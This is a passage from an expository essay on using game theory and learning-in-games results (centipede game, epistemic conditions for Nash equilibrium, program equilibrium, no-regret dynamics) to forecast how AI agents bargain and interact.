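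Rationality alone rules out only 7. To rule out 6, an agent must also be certain that the other is rational, and reaching 0 takes six layers of such certainty. With two layers, each agent might still choose anything from 0 to 4. Level-k models limit the depth of this kind of reasoning.

Yet Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that typical learning algorithms would also converge to 0. These algorithms can do so without representing what the other agent believes, so a solution concept can yield correct predictions even when the agents do not reason as its derivation assumes. In the threat game, by contrast, common knowledge of rationality does not help predict play, because every strategy is rationalizable.

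### What to believe after a surprise

In games where players move in turn, rationality might seem to rule out more. Battigalli and Siniscalchi use a version of the centipede game, in which two players alternately choose whether to stop or continue:

| How the game ends | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops at its first turn | 1 | 0 |
| Player 2 stops at its first turn | 0 | 2 |
| Player 1 stops at its second turn | 3 | 1 |
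| Player 2 stops at its second turn | 2 | 4 |
| Nobody stops | 5 | 3 |

On the last turn, Player 2 would stop to earn 4 instead of 3. Player 1 would therefore stop one turn earlier, for 3 instead of 2. Player 2 would stop the turn before that, for 2 instead of 1, so Player 1 stops immediately. Player 1 earns 1 and Player 2 earns 0, although both would earn more in any of the last three endings.

Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games where players see all earlier moves. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) sets out his model, which has a set of possible states of the world. Each player knows its own strategy and which group of states contains the true one, but cannot tell the states within that group apart.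 The result holds in any state where rationality is common knowledge.

The argument has a problem if Player 1 continues. According to the argument, a rational Player 1 would have stopped, so Player 2 now has evidence against something it was certain of. Suppose Player 2 concludes that Player 1 will continue again with probability *p*. Continuing earns Player 2 an expected 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, and stopping earns 2, so it should continue if *p* is above 1/3. A Player 1 that foresees this can rationally continue at its first turn to collect 3 at its second.

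Binmore had questioned backward induction on these grounds in 1987, arguing that rational players would not necessarily return to their backward-induction strategies after a deviation. Reny argued similarly that common belief in rationality may be impossible to maintain at some of the positions where backward induction relies on it. In *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996), Stalnaker traced the difficulty to deliberation, which requires players to think about situations they know will never occur. He argued in *Belief revision in games* (1998) that whether a choice is rational depends partly on how the player would revise its beliefs after surprising information.

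Stalnaker also proved that common knowledge of rationality does not imply backward induction, which appears to contradict Aumann. Both results require a player to be rational at every position "if it were to reach" that position. Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, showed that both can be true because they interpret that phrase differently. Aumann evaluates the player's choice using its current beliefs, while Stalnaker allows its beliefs to be different once it reaches the position.

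Ben-Porath's *Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backward Induction in Perfect Information Games* shows that if players are certain of one another's rationality only when the game begins, the possible outcomes are those left after one round of deleting weakly dominated strategies, followed by repeated deletion of strictly dominated ones. In the game above, the first round removes Player 2's plan of never stopping. The next removes Player 1's plan of never stopping, because a suitable mixture of its other two plans always does better. Deletion ends there. Player 2 may still plan to continue once, since it starts out certain that Player 1 will stop and may believe anything if Player 1 continues instead. Three of the five endings therefore remain possible.

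Asheim (1999) describes Aumann and Ben-Porath as reaching opposite conclusions. This is partly because Aumann assumes knowledge, which cannot be false, whereas Ben-Porath assumes certainty, which can be. In *On the Centipede Game*, Aumann (1998) weakened his assumption for that game and showed that common knowledge of rational choices at the positions play actually reaches is enough for his conclusion. But a forecaster can rarely assume that AI agents' beliefs are infallible, so Ben-Porath's looser forecast is safer unless the forecaster has some information about how the agents respond to surprises.

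#### Keeping faith in the other player

Battigalli and Siniscalchi give one such response. A player strongly believes a hypothesis if it is certain of it at the start and remains certain until the evidence contradicts it. Their players attribute to an opponent the highest level of strategic sophistication that fits what they have seen. When a move shows that the opponent is not both rational and that sophisticated, they assume a lower level of sophistication, and they give up on rationality only as a last resort.

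In the centipede game, a rational Player 2 would not continue at its last turn. A Player 1 that strongly believes in Player 2's rationality therefore plans to stop by its second turn. If Player 1 unexpectedly continues at its first turn, Player 2 can no longer credit it with the highest level of sophistication, but can still believe that Player 1 strongly believes in Player 2's rationality. Player 2 then expects Player 1 to stop at its next turn, so Player 2 stops now. Player 1 foresees this and stops at its first turn.

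Battigalli and Siniscalchi proved that enough layers of such beliefs produce the backward-induction outcome in every finite game where players see all earlier moves and no player is indifferent between endings. Arieli's *Backward Induction and Common Strong Belief of Rationality* (2010) later gave a more direct proof of a related result.

The two theories again agree only on the path of play, as they did in Perea's game. In a game from Reny, the order of moves is the same but the payoffs for the five endings are 3, 0; 1, 2; 2, 1; 0, 3; and 4, 0. Under backward induction, each player again stops at the first opportunity. But if Player 1 continues, it gives up a sure 3, and only the last ending gives it more. If Player 2 still considers Player 1 rational, it expects Player 1 to continue again, so it continues too, planning to stop at the end and get 3. Both theories predict that Player 1 stops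 immediately, but an experimenter could tell them apart by forcing Player 1 to continue and recording whether Player 2 stops.

The same experiment would be useful on a learned agent even if the agent has no explicit theory of its opponent. In the centipede game, an agent in Player 2's position that continues after the forced move acts as if *p* were above 1/3, and one that stops acts as if *p* were below 1/3.

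Training can also remove explanations of an opponent's move that an agent would otherwise consider. *Forward induction reasoning revisited* (Battigalli and Friedenberg, 2012) shows that, under strong belief in rationality, players whose context leads them to rule out certain beliefs may be unable to explain an opponent's move as rational. Outcomes that the unrestricted theory excludes can then become possible. An agent that has only met opponents who stop at once might have no basis for treating a decision to continue as a clever move rather than a malfunction.

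### What Nash equilibrium requires

Nash equilibrium requires players to be right about one another as well as rational. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) begins with the easiest case, in which every player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will choose. Their choices then form a Nash equilibrium. This follows directly from the definition, and no player needs to know what the others know.

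Players seldom know the others' choices, so the main theorems concern players' conjectures, which are probability distributions over what the others will do. Each player picks a definite action, and a mixed strategy represents the other players' uncertainty about which one.

The theorem for two players requires mutual knowledge, but not common knowledge, of both players' payoffs, rationality and conjectures. The two conjectures then form a Nash equilibrium. Target knows Threatener's conjecture and payoffs and knows that Threatener is rational, so any action that Target thinks Threatener might choose must be a best response to Threatener's own conjecture. The same holds with the roles reversed. Each conjecture therefore contains only best responses to the other, as a Nash equilibrium requires.

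In the threat game, this rules out the collision in which Threatener is certain that Target will give in and Target is certain that Threatener would drop the threat. If Threatener knew Target's conjecture, it would realise that Target would refuse.

With three or more players, the conditions are more demanding. Two players may have different conjectures about a third, in which case it is unclear which of them should count as the third player's mixed strategy. Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem for this case requires the following:

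- The players have a common prior, meaning that any differences between their probability assessments come only from differences in information.
- Payoffs and rationality are mutual knowledge.
- The conjectures are common knowledge.

All players then agree in their conjectures about any given player, and the agreed conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

Players can agree in their conjectures about each individual, know one another's conjectures, share a common prior and have common knowledge of rationality, yet hold conjectures that are not a Nash equilibrium. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, Rowena and Colin each show one side of a coin, and Rowena wins if the sides match. Matt, who does not affect their payoffs, chooses between a certain payoff of 2 and a bet that pays 3 if the sides match and nothing otherwise. In the only Nash equilibrium, the coins match half the time, so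 the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt declines it. But Matt may think the coins will match with probability 3/4, even though he thinks each coin is equally likely to show either side. The bet is then worth 2.25, so he takes it. These conjectures meet all the conditions above but are not a Nash equilibrium, because Matt believes the two choices are correlated. That belief would be natural if Rowena and Colin were copies of one AI model.

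Game theorists also build some agreement between opponents' beliefs into the notion of a strategy. Rubinstein proposed reading the off-path part of a player's strategy as the opponents' beliefs about that player. On this reading, assigning the player one strategy implies that all the opponents hold the same belief, which Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen, in *Philosophy of Game Theory*, think may be implausible.

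Aumann and Brandenburger give an example of how one player could know another's conjecture. A car buyer knows that the salesman has statistics about how customers bargain, and she knows what those statistics are, so she knows his conjecture about her. An AI agent that bargains with many similar customers could be in the salesman's position, and a well-informed counterpart could be in the buyer's. The example is less convincing for a rare negotiation with high stakes, because there would be no comparable statistics.

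Agents that fail these conditions may still play a Nash equilibrium, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Aumann and Brandenburger note that players can blunder into an equilibrium without knowing much. But a forecaster who expects a Nash equilibrium from agents that fail the conditions needs some other reason, such as a training process that leads to one.

### Matching expectations in a stag hunt

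Even players who satisfy every assumption about rationality may not know which equilibrium to expect. The standard example is the stag hunt, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* presents with these payoffs:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Hunt hare | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

A hunter who thinks the partner will hunt stag with probability *s* expects a payoff of 2*s* from hunting stag and 1 from hunting hare, so hunting stag is better if *s* is above 1/2. It is a Nash equilibrium for both to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Common knowledge of rationality rules out neither action, because each is the best response to some belief about the partner that is consistent with the partner being rational.

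The hunters' conjectures are also in equilibrium when each considers the other equally likely to hunt stag or hare. Each is then indifferent between the two, so any of the four outcomes can occur, including one hunter waiting for a stag alone. This is consistent with Aumann and Brandenburger's two-player theorem, which implies that the conjectures are in equilibrium but not that the actions are.

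In Schelling's theory of focal points, players coordinate by using details that the payoff table leaves out, such as the names of the strategies or the players' shared experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is little systematic work on what makes a strategy focal, since this depends on the players' backgrounds. Players might instead coordinate on the equilibrium that is best for everyone, especially if they can talk beforehand, but it is unclear whether talking helps in general.

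For learned agents, the shared background would have to come from training. Suppose one developer trains agents in a population that settled on stag, and another trains agents in a population that settled on hare. Each agent does as well as it can within its own population. When agents from the two populations meet, the one playing stag earns 0 and the one playing hare earns 1. Predicting that outcome requires knowing which equilibrium each agent learned, not just that each learned one.

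### DiGiovanni's case against assuming equilibrium

In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni argues that this problem is severe enough in AI bargaining that forecasters should stop assuming Nash equilibrium and model what the agents believe. He quotes Pearce, one of the inventors of rationalizability, as saying that a player can deduce an opponent's choice by imagining itself in the opponent's position only if there is a unique rational choice. Rationality does not guarantee this uniqueness, so it has to be assumed separately.

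DiGiovanni considers two advanced AI agents, Alice and Bob, that want different shares of something. Each bargains through a program whose demands can depend on information about the other's program. The programs make the agents' commitments fully credible, and the agents can overcome any problems with private information. It might seem that such agents should always reach compatible demands.

#### Why an agent might choose not to look

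Bob could avoid conflict by reading Alice's program before he chooses his own. But suppose Alice's program can detect that he has read it. Someone who reads it first probably plans to adapt to it, so Alice has an incentive to include a clause that demands more from Bob if he has read it. If Bob expects such a clause, reading the program makes conflict less likely but also gets him a worse deal.

In a hypothetical example, Alice and Bob are dividing 10 units. If Bob looks at Alice's program, he expects it to demand 8, and he accepts 2. If he commits to demanding 5 without looking, he gets 5 if the program accepts and 0 if there is conflict. If the program accepts with probability *a*, his expected payoff from committing is 5*a*, so he prefers not to look when *a* is above 0.4. At *a* = 0.6, he commits without looking even though he expects conflict 40% of the time.

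Bob could also look for a safer program, such as one that starts with an ambitious demand and lowers it whenever the two programs' demands are incompatible. But Alice then has an incentive to demand more from any program that does this, so Bob faces the same choice as before.

Alice and Bob might also reason so similarly that each can treat its own choice as settling the other's. DiGiovanni replies that two agents may share a decision theory (a general account of how to choose) without sharing a whole decision procedure. They may still differ in how they model the problem, which evidence they find salient and what shortcuts they take.

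This is an objection to forecasting with Nash equilibrium because the two-player theorem requires the agents to know each other's conjectures, and these agents have a reason to avoid learning them before they commit. DiGiovanni says he knows of no standard justification for predicting Nash equilibrium that explicitly acknowledges this incentive. He concludes that nothing guarantees compatible demands, but he does not claim that clashes are inevitable or that risking them is always rational.

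#### Objections and replies

One objection is that capable agents will have accurate beliefs because they can learn from each other's past behaviour. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem gives conditions under which rational learners in a repeated game come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium. DiGiovanni replies that the relevant beliefs are about the other agent's strategy in the present interaction. Alice cannot be sure how to extrapolate from Bob's earlier choices, because they rested on beliefs he has since revised and may have come from dealings with lower stakes or better enforcement. This reply is persuasive for a rare and important negotiation, but much weaker for agents that make thousands of similar small deals a day, where the past is a good guide to the next case.

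Another objection is that rational agents can predict one another by introspection, since they reason alike. DiGiovanni thinks it more realistic that rational agents fall into several clusters, and that introspection only works within a cluster. How much this matters depends on how many clusters there are. If most agents in a market ran on the same few models, introspection would often be accurate, although an agent still couldn't use it to learn which model it was facing.

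Another possible objection is that observed behaviour fits equilibrium models. DiGiovanni says this seems false, or at least needs evidence, because people routinely deviate from equilibrium even in games far simpler than bargaining through programs. But human play cannot establish whether trained systems behave as equilibrium models predict.

DiGiovanni also finds Bayesian Nash equilibrium inadequate. It allows players to be uncertain about one another's private information, but assumes they know how each type of player would behave, as Target did in the example with vengeful Threateners. He wants to represent uncertainty about the strategies themselves.

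#### Does modelling beliefs rule anything out?

DiGiovanni's alternative follows Stalnaker, who held that there is no special concept of rationality for interactive decisions. On this view, other agents' actions are uncertain facts about the world, like the weather, and their payoffs matter only as evidence of what they will do. A forecaster should therefore ask what an agent believes and which action the agent would expect to have the best outcome.

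Without restrictions on beliefs, this approach predicts almost nothing. In the example with 10 units, Bob concedes if *a* is low and commits if it is high, and his commitment leads to either an even split or a conflict. The approach permits all of these outcomes, so it scores zero on Selten's measure of predictive success. It is slightly looser than rationalizability, which requires Bob to believe that Alice is rational.

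The forecast becomes informative when the forecaster fixes the beliefs in advance. Suppose an experimenter trains Bob against a population of Alices, 60 percent of which accept a blind demand for 5. If Bob's beliefs match that frequency, he should commit blind, because that is worth 3 on average and looking first is worth 2. If conflict gives Bob −10 instead of 0, committing blind is worth 5*a* − 10(1 − *a*), where *a* is the probability he assigns to acceptance. This exceeds 2 only if *a* is above 0.8, so with the same beliefs he should look first. An agent that did the opposite in both cases would refute the forecast.

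The prediction also depends on Alice not knowing about the change. If she learned that conflict had become worse for Bob, she might demand more. If conflict became worse for both of them, Bob might become more confident that she would accept, and *a* could rise above the new threshold. An analyst who could adjust *a* after seeing the result could explain any outcome, just as an analyst who adjusts payoffs can.

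Under DiGiovanni's method, an agent that commits without looking at the other side's demands may still consider other information about it. Forecasters sometimes make the plausible-sounding argument that such an agent "reasons as if it moves first" and so would ignore all information about the other side. DiGiovanni gives the example of an offer to take part in a safe Pareto improvement, an arrangement that changes how agents bargain without leaving any of them worse off. An agent would ignore such an offer only if it expected to do worse by considering it. Its reasons for not reading the other side's demands may not apply to the offer, so the forecaster has to argue separately that the agent would ignore it.

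DiGiovanni's argument gives good reason not to assume Nash equilibrium in one-off bargaining between agents that can commit, but it is weaker as a replacement for that assumption. Predicting what the agents will do instead requires measuring or bounding their beliefs, and DiGiovanni expects only coarse-grained conclusions.

### Commitments that others can read

Software agents can sometimes let an opponent inspect their strategy, which human players usually cannot do. Threatener can therefore show that it is no longer able to drop its threat. It installs a program that always carries out the threat if Target refuses, and lets Target read the program before Target replies. Target then gives in, so Threatener gains by installing the program and making the threat.

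This is the subgame perfect equilibrium of the larger game, which includes the decision to install. Threatener's payoff would still be 1 lower if it carried out the threat than if it dropped it. But Threatener made its decision earlier, when it expected to gain from installing, and subgame perfection requires a best response only where a player still has a decision to make.

The effect depends on who commits first and who can see it. If Target visibly installs a program that always refuses, Threatener makes no threat, because a committed threat would earn it −2. If both must choose without seeing the other's program, a committed threat earns Threatener 7*g* − 2, where *g* is the probability that Target gives in, so threatening is worthwhile only if *g* is above 2/7. "Threaten" against "give in" and "do not threaten" against "refuse" are both equilibria, so the players again need matching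 expectations. If each commits to its part of the equilibrium it prefers, Threatener gets −2 and Target gets −10.

#### Program equilibrium

Mutual inspection can also make cooperation possible. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds, each with $10,000 to spend. Both value a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3, and does not value the other town's streets. In thousands of units, the payoffs are:

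| | Fund 2: global | Fund 2: local |
|---|---|---|
| Fund 1: global | 40, 40 | 20, 50 |
| Fund 1: local | 50, 20 | 30, 30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each fund does better with local spending whatever the other does, but both would prefer that both spend globally.

Each fund could instead submit a program that reads the other's program and then chooses how to spend. Tennenholtz (2004) analysed games of this kind, whose Nash equilibria are called program equilibria. In the simplest cooperative one, which Conitzer and Oesterheld also trace to several earlier writers, both funds submit a program that spends globally if the other program is identical to itself and locally otherwise. Each fund then earns 40. A fund that submitted any other program would face local spending and earn at most 30.

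A single extra character in one program would break this equilibrium. Later researchers proposed more robust designs, some of which cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate. Another design, by Oesterheld, cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. The random cooperation keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. If ε is 1 percent, each level of simulation has a 1 percent chance of ending the chain, so the chain ends after about a hundred levels on average.

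Suppose a fund faces this program and spends globally with probability *x*. Its expected payoff in thousands is 30 + 20ε + (10 − 20ε)*x*, which rises with *x* as long as ε is below one half. At ε = 0.01, always spending locally earns 30.2, while always spending globally earns 40. Copying therefore rewards cooperation even when the two programs' code differs.

As a forecast, program equilibrium has the same weakness as Nash equilibrium in the stag hunt. Two programs that always spend locally are also in equilibrium, since neither fund can gain by changing its program alone. Inspection makes the better outcome possible, but it doesn't lead the funds to expect it.

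Conitzer and Oesterheld observe that the theory assumes rational reasoning by the people who submit the programs, but does not address how an agent itself should learn or reason. That suits developers choosing between programs they understand. The theory is harder to apply to a trained neural network, because its parameters alone do not reveal what it would do in a situation it has never faced. An opponent could run a copy to find out, but would have to run it on the right inputs.

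#### When one's own choice is evidence

Agents may also be similar without being able to read each other. Suppose the same model manages both funds. Each copy could reason that the other will probably make the same choice, and that it should therefore spend globally. This reasoning holds under evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by the outcome one would expect after learning that one had taken it. It fails under causal decision theory, because one fund's choice does not cause the other's, and local spending is better for each fund whatever the other does.

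If the agent reasons evidentially and thinks the other fund will match its choice with probability *r*, it values global spending at 40*r* + 20(1 − *r*) and local spending at 30*r* + 50(1 − *r*), so it prefers global spending when *r* is above 3/4. If it reasons causally, it always values local spending 10 higher than global spending.

This alters the best-response condition on which the other concepts rest. In a Nash equilibrium, a player chooses its action *a* to maximise

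Σ *p*(*b*) *u*(*a*, *b*)

where *p*(*b*) is the probability that the other player chooses *b*, and the sum runs over all values of *b*. A player that treats its own choice as evidence maximises

Σ *p*(*b* | *a*) *u*(*a*, *b*)

where *p*(*b* | *a*) is the probability of *b* given that the player itself chooses *a*. The two conditions coincide when the players' choices are independent. When they are not, a pair of strategies can satisfy the second condition without being a Nash equilibrium, as global spending by both funds does. Meulemans and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop an equilibrium concept for agents that treat their own choices as evidence about others.

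Whether a trained agent behaves this way depends on how it learned. Conitzer and Oesterheld report a finding by Bell and colleagues that softmax Q-learners, which estimate each action's value from experience and choose higher-valued ones more often, behave more like causal reasoners. They also cite several learning methods that produce behaviour closer to evidential reasoning. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that two agents will cooperate just because they are copies.

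The evidential condition also relies on beliefs that experience may never test. An agent that always spends globally never observes how its copy would respond if the agent spent locally. If it believes the copy would also switch, it expects 30 from switching and keeps spending globally for 40. The agent would never find out if the copy would in fact continue to spend globally, in which case switching would earn 50.

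## Theory of learning in games with simultaneous moves

Agents that know too little about one another to deduce a Nash equilibrium might still reach one by learning. In the simplest setting, the same agents play many rounds of a game in which they all act at the same time. Such a game has no later situations that might go unreached, and an agent can learn any action's payoff by trying it. The agent can therefore correct a false belief, whereas Target kept its false belief in the threat game because it never refused.

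### Two kinds of regret

Much of the theory concerns regret, which is how much more a player would have earned with some alternative, against the same play by the others. External regret takes as the alternative one fixed action in every round. Let *a*(*t*) be the combination of actions in round *t*, and let *a*₋ᵢ(*t*) be the part of it that the other players chose. After *T* rounds, player *i*'s regret for action *k* is

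(1/*T*) Σₜ [*u*ᵢ(*k*, *a*₋ᵢ(*t*)) − *u*ᵢ(*a*(*t*))]

and its external regret is the largest of these values. Swap regret allows finer alternatives. A swap rule φ names a replacement for each action, such as "paper whenever I chose rock, otherwise no change". Swap regret is the most that any such rule would have added to the average payoff:

max over φ of (1/*T*) Σₜ [*u*ᵢ(φ(*a*ᵢ(*t*)), *a*₋ᵢ(*t*)) − *u*ᵢ(*a*(*t*))]

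Swap regret is never smaller than external regret, because replacing every action with the same action *k* is one of the allowed swap rules. Both measures hold the other players' actions fixed, although in a repeated game those players might have responded to the change.

Simple learning rules can reduce external regret to zero or below against any opponent. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, credit this result to Hannan. One such rule is regret matching, which chooses each action with probability proportional to its positive regret. An agent whose regret is 0.3 for one action, 0.1 for another and negative for the rest would choose the first with probability 3/4 in the next round.

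Now suppose that every player has low regret. Let *z*(*a*) be the share of the *T* rounds in which the players chose the combination *a*. Averaging over rounds is the same as weighting each combination by *z*, so if player *i*'s external regret is at most ε, then for every action *k*

Σ *z*(*a*) *u*ᵢ(*a*) ≥ Σ *z*(*a*) *u*ᵢ(*k*, *a*₋ᵢ) − ε

where the sums run over all combinations *a*. With ε = 0 and the inequality true for every player, this is the definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium. As regret vanishes, average play therefore approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Putting φ(*a*ᵢ) in place of *k* gives the same result for swap regret and correlated equilibrium.

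Suppose a mediator draws a combination of actions from *z* and privately tells each player its part. In a correlated equilibrium, no player gains by disobeying after hearing its instruction. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player may gain by disobeying at that point, but not by committing to one fixed action before hearing the instruction.

Both results describe the average of play, not the strategies the agents end with. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) cites cases in which the average has strong guarantees while play itself cycles, diverges or becomes chaotic. Developers usually deploy the policy that training ended with, and a theorem about the average does not predict that policy.

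### An equilibrium that uses a dominated action

Coarse correlated equilibrium can include behaviour that no rational player would choose. Take rock-paper-scissors with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0.3 to each player for a tie. Add a fourth action that works exactly like rock but always pays its user 0.1 less. The payoffs to the player choosing the row are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Copy of rock |
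|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.3 | −1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Paper | 1 | 0.3 | −1 | 1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0.3 | −1 |
| Copy of rock | 0.2 | −1.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Rock strictly dominates the copy because it gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. Suppose both players choose the copy in a third of the rounds, both choose paper in another third, and both choose scissors in the rest. Each player averages (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3, or about 0.267. A player that had always chosen rock would have tied, lost and won equally often, averaging 0.1. Always choosing paper or always choosing scissors would also have averaged 0.1, and always choosing the copy would have averaged 0. External regret is therefore negative, and this pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium even though both players use a strictly dominated action a third of the time. It would remain one even if the copy's payoffs were as much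 as 0.6 below rock's.

The pattern is far from a correlated equilibrium because the player's swap regret is high. A player that replaced the copy with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock would have won every round and earned 1 instead of 0.267.

The payoff of 0.267 also depends on the two players changing actions in step. An analyst who recorded only how often each player chose each action, and assumed the players chose independently, would forecast a payoff of about 0.067, which is less than the payoff from always playing rock.

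Viossat and Zapechelnyuk give a more extreme example, in which average play puts weight only on dominated actions. Two players want to match, and each of the two actions has a duplicate with the same payoffs minus a small penalty. Suppose the payoff is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, before any penalty. Players who match on one duplicate half the time and on the other the rest of the time each get 1 minus the penalty. Any fixed action would get them at most 1/2, so this pattern of play is in the set for any penalty up to 1/2. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk conclude that knowing that play converges to this set is often very little help in predicting what players will do.

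No-regret agents can produce such averages. In the rock-paper-scissors game, suppose each agent plays copy, paper and scissors in turn, and switches permanently to regret matching if the other ever deviates. In the long run, neither has positive external regret against any opponent. But this looks more like a prior agreement than learning, and the usual learning rules behave better.

### Which learning rules abandon dominated actions

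Regret matching never settles into that pattern. Whenever any actions have positive regret, the agent chooses only among those, and its largest regret goes to zero. The regret for rock is always exactly 0.1 higher than the regret for its copy, so once the largest regret is below 0.1, the regret for the copy is negative and the agent stops choosing it. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove for two-player games that all rules with these two properties eventually give dominated actions no weight in average play. Their argument also covers exponential weights, a standard algorithm that raises an action's probability exponentially with its accumulated payoff.

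The replicator dynamic, a model from evolutionary biology, is the continuous-time version of exponential weights. Each action's share of play grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. The copy's growth rate is always 0.1 below rock's, so the ratio of the copy's share to rock's falls in proportion to e^(−0.1*t*), and after 50 units of time it is below 1 percent of its starting value. This holds even if the shares of rock, paper and scissors never converge.

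Other reasonable rules let the copy survive. *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2011) studies large populations whose members occasionally reconsider their action. In one of its models, the Smith dynamic, a member compares its action with another and switches at a rate proportional to the gain, if any. The paper's example is "bad" rock-paper-scissors, in which a loss lowers the payoff by more than a win raises it, with a "feeble twin" of one action added. The game above has the same form, because subtracting 0.3 from every payoff gives 0 for a tie, 0.7 for a win and −1.3 for a loss.

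In this kind of game the population keeps cycling. When scissors is common, rock and the copy both have high payoffs, and members switch to both. Members leave the copy for rock only slowly, because they gain just 0.1, and the next wave of scissors makes the copy attractive again. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that for a small enough penalty, and from most starting points, the copy's share stays above a positive minimum and exceeds 1/6 infinitely often. The proof does not establish whether 0.1 is small enough, but in their numerical work, dominated actions survive at substantial rates even when their payoffs are much lower than the alternative's.

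Their main theorem covers every deterministic rule that meets four mild conditions:

- The rule responds continuously to payoffs and to the current state of play.
- Away from equilibrium, actions that pay more tend to grow more.
- Play comes to rest only at Nash equilibria.
- An unused action that is a best response begins to spread.

For every such rule there is a game in which a dominated action survives. This theorem does not cover the replicator dynamic, because under that dynamic an action with no users never gains any. But the theorem applies again if agents mostly imitate others and occasionally pick an action directly.

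*Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) describes plausible ways of imitating that favour rare or common actions, and under these an action can persist even if another single action strictly dominates it. According to the paper, the earlier literature found that imitation always eliminates such actions. The usual models of imitation don't favour rare actions, unlike models in which agents try unused actions.

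In Hofbauer and Sandholm's models, a dominated action survives only while play keeps changing. If play converges, payoffs stop changing, and agents find the best action even with a crude learning rule. There is therefore less reason to rule out dominated actions when two agents' policies are still cycling late in training than when they have converged. Imitation that favours common actions is an exception, because a slightly worse action that nearly everyone uses can stay in use even after play converges.

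#### Actions that are dominated only after several rounds

Rationalizability also rules out actions that become dominated only after other actions are eliminated. *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2022) points out that an exact correlated equilibrium uses only rationalizable actions, but an approximate one may use none unless the approximation error is exponentially small in the number of actions. Training on finite data produces only approximate equilibria, and the paper cites earlier work by Wu and others showing that standard no-regret algorithms do reach approximate equilibria that use non-rationalizable actions.

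They designed algorithms that avoid it. The algorithms first find one rationalizable combination of actions by repeated best response. If the current actions survive some number of rounds of elimination, the best responses to them survive at least one more. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's game where two agents choose a quality from 0 to 7, an algorithm that starts from 7 moves to 6, then 5, and reaches 0 after seven steps. With two agents and eight actions each, this takes 7 × 2 × 8 = 112 payoff estimates. The algorithms then use exponential weights, modified to keep the agents on rationalizable actions while their regret falls.

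Some algorithms learn rationalizable play from a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the number of players, but deciding whether a given action is rationalizable can take exponentially many samples, because it may require checking every combination of the other players' actions. A forecaster has good grounds to assume rationalizable play from agents trained with one of these learning algorithms, but not from agents known only to have low regret, particularly when the game needs many rounds of eliminating actions.

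### Where learning does reach Nash equilibrium

Play under a learning rule often stays at a strict Nash equilibrium, in which each player's action is its only best response. In the stag hunt, both players hunting stag is a strict equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Suppose that two hunters have nearly always hunted stag together and received 2 each. Each would have received 1 from hunting hare, so the regret for hare is negative and regret matching does not choose it. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that if average play is close enough to a strict equilibrium late enough in the process, it converges to that equilibrium with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The same argument applies to hunting hare, so the result predicts that a convention will last but not which convention will form.

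None of the threat game's Nash equilibria is strict when the players choose full strategies. Whenever Threatener makes no threat, or Target always gives in, Threatener could change its response to a refusal without affecting its payoff. The stability result therefore doesn't show that this response is stable, even though it is the part of the strategy that observers most want to know about.

Mixed equilibria are much less stable. Milionis and colleagues cite proofs that, in essentially all games, follow-the-regularised-leader algorithms, a family that includes exponential weights, are not stable at equilibria with any mixing. An agent trained this way is unlikely to end at the right random mixture, even if its average strategy over training is correct.

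#### Zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and here low regret is enough. Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be the two players' separate action frequencies. If Player 1 has no external regret, its average payoff *u*₁(*z*) is at least what its best fixed action would earn against *z*₂. If Player 2 has none, *u*₁(*z*) is at most what Player 1 would get from *z*₁ against Player 2's most damaging action. Together,

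max over *k* of *u*₁(*k*, *z*₂) ≤ *u*₁(*z*) ≤ min over *s* of *u*₁(*z*₁, *s*)

Player 1 therefore can't improve on *z*₁ against *z*₂, and by the same reasoning Player 2 can't improve on *z*₂ against *z*₁. The separate averages form a Nash equilibrium, whichever no-regret rules the players used.

The result applies only to the average, and the current strategies often cycle in zero-sum games. Researchers have therefore developed methods whose current strategies converge, such as optimistic mirror descent. Milionis and colleagues list this method and several alternatives.

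Small changes to a game's payoffs can make this guarantee stop applying. If ties in the example above paid nothing, the players would earn −0.033 from the pattern with the copy. Always playing rock would earn 0, so the pattern would not be a coarse correlated equilibrium. Paying both players 0.3 for a tie gives them a shared interest in tying.

#### Potential games

In a potential game, a single function rises or falls with each player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its action. The stag hunt is one, with a function that equals 1 when the hunters choose the same action and 0 when they do not. In potential games, the rules that Viossat and Zapechelnyuk study lead average play to a connected set of Nash equilibria that all have the same payoffs. These rules also reach the unique equilibrium of any two-player game that can be solved by repeatedly eliminating strictly dominated actions.

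### Why no general guarantee exists

For games in general, the obstacle may be what each agent knows, the topology of the set of equilibria, or the amount of computation.

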